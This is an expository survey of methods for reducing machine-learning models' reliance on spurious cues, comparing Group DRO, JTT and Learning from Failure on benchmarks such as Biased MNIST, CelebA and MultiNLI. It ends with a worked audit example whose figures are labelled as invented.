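Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built Biased MNIST, a dataset with seven cues. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. The cues include the colour of the digit, its position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells. In training, each cue points to the right digit 70% of the time.

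The table compares the gains on Biased MNIST with those on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. The scores are averages over groups of test images.

| Method | Needs the cue labelled | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for rare groups | yes | +7.1 | −11.9 |
| Group DRO | yes | +8.2 | −14.8 |
| RUBi | yes | +6.9 | −3.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | −2.5 | +14.6 |
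| Spectral decoupling | no | +8.3 | −0.7 |

RUBi reweights examples using a bias model whose only input is the labelled cue. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so that a network keeps learning after it has found one dominant feature.

The three methods that need a labelled cue did well with one cue and badly with seven. In the seven-cue tests, Shrestha and colleagues labelled one cue at a time and averaged the runs, so the models could rely on the other six instead. Even with all seven labelled, every method that used the labels was less accurate than plain training. Seven labelled cues create at least ten million possible groups, almost all of them empty.

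The same problem occurred in GQA, a dataset of questions about images. Group DRO gained 2.1 points with the data divided into two groups, one for common answers and one for rare ones, but lost 25.4 points with 133,328 groups.

Learning from Failure (LfF) did best on Biased MNIST, even though each cue conflicted with the label in 30% of the training images. In the single-cue experiments by Lee and colleagues and Jung and colleagues, LfF gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on digits and small photos once the cue conflicted with the label in 20% to 30% of the training images.

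The difference makes sense because the seven cues together create a severe bias, even though the bias from each one looks moderate. If the cues vary independently, at least three point to the right digit in 97% of the images, and three seldom agree on the same wrong digit. A network could therefore get nearly every training image right without using the digit's shape. LfF can respond to the combined bias because its bias network can use any cue it finds.

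LfF's result also depends on tuning. Shrestha and colleagues tuned every method on an unbiased validation set. On CelebA, LfF's default setting gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, but low accuracy on the other groups. They had to reduce its emphasis on easy examples considerably to get the best average accuracy.

### How pretraining and architecture change the result

A cue matters only if the model can detect it. In Biased MNIST, the digit's position was as informative as the other cues, but the convolutional network that Shrestha and colleagues used hardly relied on it. Its accuracy differed by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the method, between images where the position was aligned and images where it was conflicting. When they kept the training data the same but added layers that give the network the coordinates of each pixel, the difference grew to between 11 and 26 points.

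Pretraining can make the real feature easier to use, which reduces the number of conflicting examples a model needs. In Lovering and colleagues' grammar experiments, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 eventually learned the real feature in all 20 pairs, while a network that started with only pretrained word vectors learned it in 11.

The amount of pretraining matters too. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They conclude that pretraining can make a model tend to use the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. They also distinguish being able to detect a grammatical feature from tending to use it, so a model that can detect the feature may still follow the superficial cue.

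BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but different pretraining. In all of Shinoda and colleagues' comparisons, RoBERTa needed fewer bits to learn the answers, and it did better on questions for which none of the three cues worked. If plain training already makes a model follow the real feature more often, there is less for debiasing to correct. This fits some earlier results on HANS, where RoBERTa gained less than BERT from Less-Learn-Shortcut and from retraining on forgotten examples. But RoBERTa gained slightly more than BERT from product of experts, so better pretraining doesn't always mean a smaller gain.

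The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Ravichander and colleagues repeated their three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model than BERT, and again found that debiasing shifted reliance to the hidden cue. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, T5 needed more conflicting examples than BERT, but they suspect this was because they trained T5 with a different output format from the one used in its pretraining.

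### Language models after pretraining

Ease of learning also matters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for good outputs instead of ordinary labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies Lovering and colleagues' approach to this kind of training in ten set-ups covering sentiment and toxicity. For GPT-2, the ratio of the cue's MDL to the real feature's ranged from 0.19, where the cue was about five times as easy to extract, to 5.64, where it was more than five times as hard. Training favoured the feature that was easier to extract. The effect of a reward that correlates with a superficial property of a text could therefore vary greatly with how easily the model detects that property.

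A language model can also pick up a cue from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) uses prompts whose examples fit two features equally well, then checks which feature the model follows. Instructions could change the model's preference, especially in models trained to follow instructions. For these models, a description of the task can partly substitute for the examples in ordinary training where the two features conflict.

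## Predicting the gain from the errors of a plainly trained model

One can also train a model plainly and see where it fails, instead of counting cues. This is usually measured by the gap between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the group where it does worst. If a model is right on 90% of all examples but only 60% of its worst group, the gap is 30 points. In published results, debiasing training tends to help more when this gap is larger. This is partly because a larger gap leaves more room for improvement, and a gap can also have causes other than reliance on a cue.

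### Three datasets with natural cues

Kuang and colleagues report the necessary figures for three datasets. In MultiNLI, the cue is a negation word. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is a mention of a demographic identity, such as "Muslim" or "female". In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the cue is gender. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the gains are in worst-group accuracy.

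| Dataset | Plain, average | Plain, worst group | Gap | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 80.1% | 76.4% | 3.7 | +2.3 | −3.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 50.9% | 41.2 | +29.3 | +8.6 |
| CelebA | 95.8% | 45.6% | 50.2 | +45.9 | +27.6 |

The size of the rarest group would not have predicted these differences. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this group makes up 0.7% of the training data in both MultiNLI and CivilComments, and 0.9% in CelebA.

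Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, minimises the average loss of the worst group. In the earlier example of 100 sentence pairs, the average loss might be 0.1 on the 27 contradictions with "not", 2.0 on the 3 entailments with "not", and 0.3 on each of the two groups without it. Plain training minimises the average over all 100 pairs, which is then 0.297. Halving the loss on the 3 entailments with "not" lowers this average by only 0.03, but it lowers the loss that Group DRO minimises from 2.0 to 1.0.

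Just Train Twice (JTT) trains without group labels. It first trains a model plainly, usually for a shorter time, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. Suppose the first model gets the 3 conflicting pairs and 5 merely difficult ones wrong, and JTT gives all eight a weight of 10. The conflicting pairs then have 17% of the total weight instead of 3%, but the difficult ones have 29%. When a cue causes few of the first model's errors, most of the extra weight goes to difficult or mislabelled examples, which may be why JTT lost accuracy on MultiNLI.

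Group DRO recovered 61% of the gap on MultiNLI, 71% on CivilComments and 92% on CelebA. JTT recovered 21% on CivilComments and 55% on CelebA. The gap therefore indicates roughly how much can be recovered, but the share actually recovered depends on the method and the labels available to it.

A better first model also helps. Kuang and colleagues' repair destroys the features of the task. They applied it to JTT's first model by shuffling the words in the texts and turning the CelebA photos grey. JTT's gains then became −0.7, +15.0 and +36.1 points, still without group labels in training.

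The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of success because it also shrinks when average accuracy falls. On CelebA, JTT reduced the gap by 43 points, but only 28 of those came from higher worst-group accuracy. The other 15 came from a drop in average accuracy, from 95.8% to 80.5%.

### Twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, then ran the best one with three seeds. The table uses their results with group labels available, and its last column gives the largest gain from any of 18 methods. These gains are optimistic because they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set.

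| Dataset | Gap | Group DRO | JTT | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | 98.3 | +19.3 | 0.0 | +27.8 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 72.4 | +53.9 | +47.2 | +54.4 |
| NICO++ (objects in six settings) | 46.9 | +0.2 | +2.4 | +5.7 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 36.7 | +24.3 | +11.1 | +25.8 |
| CelebA | 32.5 | +26.4 | +7.4 | +27.8 |
| CivilComments | 21.7 | +6.9 | +0.6 | +10.0 |
| Living17 (animals) | 19.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
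| Waterbirds | 15.0 | +9.5 | +2.9 | +21.9 |
| MultiNLI | 14.1 | +9.2 | +2.3 | +9.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 9.3 | +5.5 | −1.6 | +5.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 8.7 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ImageNetBG (swapped backgrounds) | 7.4 | −2.8 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

The correlation between the gap and the best gain is 0.69, but it depends heavily on a few datasets. It falls to 0.44 without the two datasets with the largest gaps, then rises to 0.80 without NICO++ as well. The paper's summary lists different worst-group scores for CXRMultisite, MIMICNotes and Living17. With those scores, the correlation is 0.52.

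The gap still correlates more strongly with the best gain here than the association between cue and label does. For ten of the datasets, Yang and colleagues report the normalised mutual information between cue and label, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Its correlation with the best gain is 0.02, compared with 0.65 for the gap on the same ten datasets.

Group labels matter more on some datasets than on others. When Yang and colleagues had no group labels for training or model selection, the best gain fell from 9.2 to 0.4 points on MultiNLI and from 27.8 to 16.5 on CelebA. On CheXpert, the best final score was almost the same with labels (76.0%) and without (75.8%). One of CheXpert's two classes is rare, and a method can correct for that with the ordinary class labels.

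Newer methods may reduce the need for group labels. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their method, which uses no labels for the cue, raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over plain training.

### The built-in part of the relation

The gap and the gain share a term:

gap = plain average − plain worst group

gain = debiased worst group − plain worst group

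A low worst-group score under plain training increases both the gap between the average and worst-group scores and the gain from debiasing. Suppose plainly trained models average 90% on each of two datasets, and debiasing brings the worst-group score to 75% on both. If the plainly trained models score 70% and 40% on the worst group, the gaps are 20 and 50 points and the gains are 5 and 35 points. The second dataset has the larger gap and the larger gain only because its worst-group score was lower before debiasing.

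If the three scores were unrelated and varied equally between datasets, the gap and the gain would still have a correlation of 0.5. One can estimate this built-in correlation for the 12 datasets by shuffling the best debiased scores among them, which breaks the link to the plain scores. The expected correlation is then about 0.6, and 12 datasets are too few to distinguish this from the actual 0.69.

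Some of the built-in relation between the gap and the gain is useful, since a model that starts at 95% cannot gain 20 points. But random error also makes the two rise and fall together. If a plain run happens to score 5 points too low on the worst group, both the gap and the gain come out about 5 points too high. Measuring them with separate plain runs avoids this.

The gain can also exceed the gap. On Waterbirds, the best method, deep feature reweighting, gained 21.9 points although the gap was 15.0, because average accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%. This method trains a model plainly and then retrains only its last layer on balanced validation data with group labels.

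### Gaps with other causes

The two largest gaps in the table have little to do with cues. In MIMICNotes, a model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and each group is a combination of outcome and gender. Gender and death are almost unrelated in these data, but only about one patient in ten dies. The plain model recognised roughly a fifth of the deaths, so its worst group scored 18.7%. The best method adjusts for the number of examples in each class and does not require gender labels.

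The hospital is a strong cue in CXRMultisite, where the task is to recognise pneumonia. 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital dataset, and 90% of the healthy ones come from another. But only about 1.7% of the X-rays show pneumonia, and the plain model's scores match those of a model that predicts "healthy" for every X-ray. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 0%, and would have been 0% even without the hospital cue.

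Some combinations of object and setting in NICO++ never occur in the training data, so reweighting cannot emphasise them. Even the best method recovered only 12% of the gap. Yang and colleagues found more generally that rebalancing the examples slightly reduced worst-group accuracy on datasets whose test groups are missing from training.

NICO++ also has 360 groups with at most 50 test images each, and with so many small groups, part of any gap is noise. Even a model equally accurate on all of them, with the same average of 84.5%, would show a gap of about 16 points, because at least one group would probably score far below the average by chance.

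The gap also depends on how the model is trained, not only on the dataset. On CelebA, Kuang and colleagues found a gap of 50.2 points after training an image network from scratch. Yang and colleagues found a gap of 32.5 points after starting from a pretrained network and choosing the version with the best worst-group score. When they compared selection rules, choosing by overall accuracy instead lowered the worst-group score on CelebA by 18.6 points, averaged over methods. The selection rule could therefore account for the whole difference between the two gaps. It cannot explain the results on MultiNLI, where Kuang and colleagues found the smaller gap (3.7 points against 14.1) and JTT lost accuracy.

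Even a real gap does not guarantee that a method can close it. Several methods lost accuracy on image data with 20% conflicting examples, although a gap remained.

Finally, someone has to define the groups. A model may have no gap between comments that mention religion and comments that don't, yet fail on comments in dialect, and nobody will notice if the test set doesn't mark dialect. A test set in which the cue fails, such as HANS, can replace group labels, but it only detects reliance on the cues it was built to test.

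Li and colleagues' method offers a partial check for unknown cues. It looks for training examples whose internal representation is closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. In their simplified model with two classes, such examples reveal a cue if

(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

where ρ is the share of aligned examples and B is the strength of the cue relative to the real feature. At 95% aligned, the cue has to be only slightly stronger than the real feature. At 60%, it has to be more than 2.2 times as strong, so the check would miss many cues in lightly biased data.

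### A worked audit

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer messages, half of them complaints, and wants a model to recognise the complaints. All figures in this example are invented.

The word "refund" occurs in 900 complaints and 100 other messages, so its biased degree is 0.90, far higher than chance would produce with 1,000 occurrences. But only 10% of all messages contain the word, and only 1% contain it without being complaints. These counts are not enough to tell whether a model will depend on the word.

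A random test set of 2,000 messages would contain about 20 that mention a refund without being complaints. If the model is right on 60% of them, the standard error is 11 points. The company therefore collects 400 such messages, which reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points. It also sets aside separate validation messages for choosing the settings.

To measure the gap, the company trains three models without debiasing and averages their accuracy in each group. The last column of the table belongs to a later step.

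| Group | Training messages | Plain | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, with "refund" | 900 | 98% | 97% |
| Complaint, without | 4,100 | 88% | 87% |
| Other, with "refund" | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| Other, without | 4,900 | 92% | 91% |

Weighted by how common each group is, the plain average is 90.6%, so the gap is 30.6 points.

To check whether the word "refund" causes the errors, the company replaces it with "receipt" in the 400 test messages and runs the plain models again. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, the word accounts for most of the gap. If it stays near 60%, the messages are probably hard for another reason, and a method that targets the word is unlikely to help. The replacement can make some messages unnatural or change their meaning, so someone should read a sample of them.

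**Compare one debiasing method over several seeds.** The company knows the cue and can label the groups automatically, so it chooses Group DRO. It trains five new plain models and five debiased ones, using the same five seeds for both. These are the scores on the worst group:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58% | 63% | 60% | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| Group DRO | 69% | 71% | 74% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
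| Gain | +11 | +8 | +14 | +9 | +8 | +10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 7 to 13 points. If the company had trained only one model of each kind, it could have found a gain anywhere from 3 points (66% against 63%) to 17 points (74% against 57%), depending on the seeds. The interval covers only the variation between training runs. All ten models are tested on the same 400 messages, so the choice of messages adds some further uncertainty.

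Group DRO recovered about a third of the gap, but accuracy fell by a point in every other group, and average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.7%. If future messages have the same mix of groups, the company will make more mistakes overall with the debiased model. It would make fewer only if messages that mention a refund without being complaints rose from 1% to more than about 9% of the total. The company might still accept lower overall accuracy if mistakes on those messages were especially serious.
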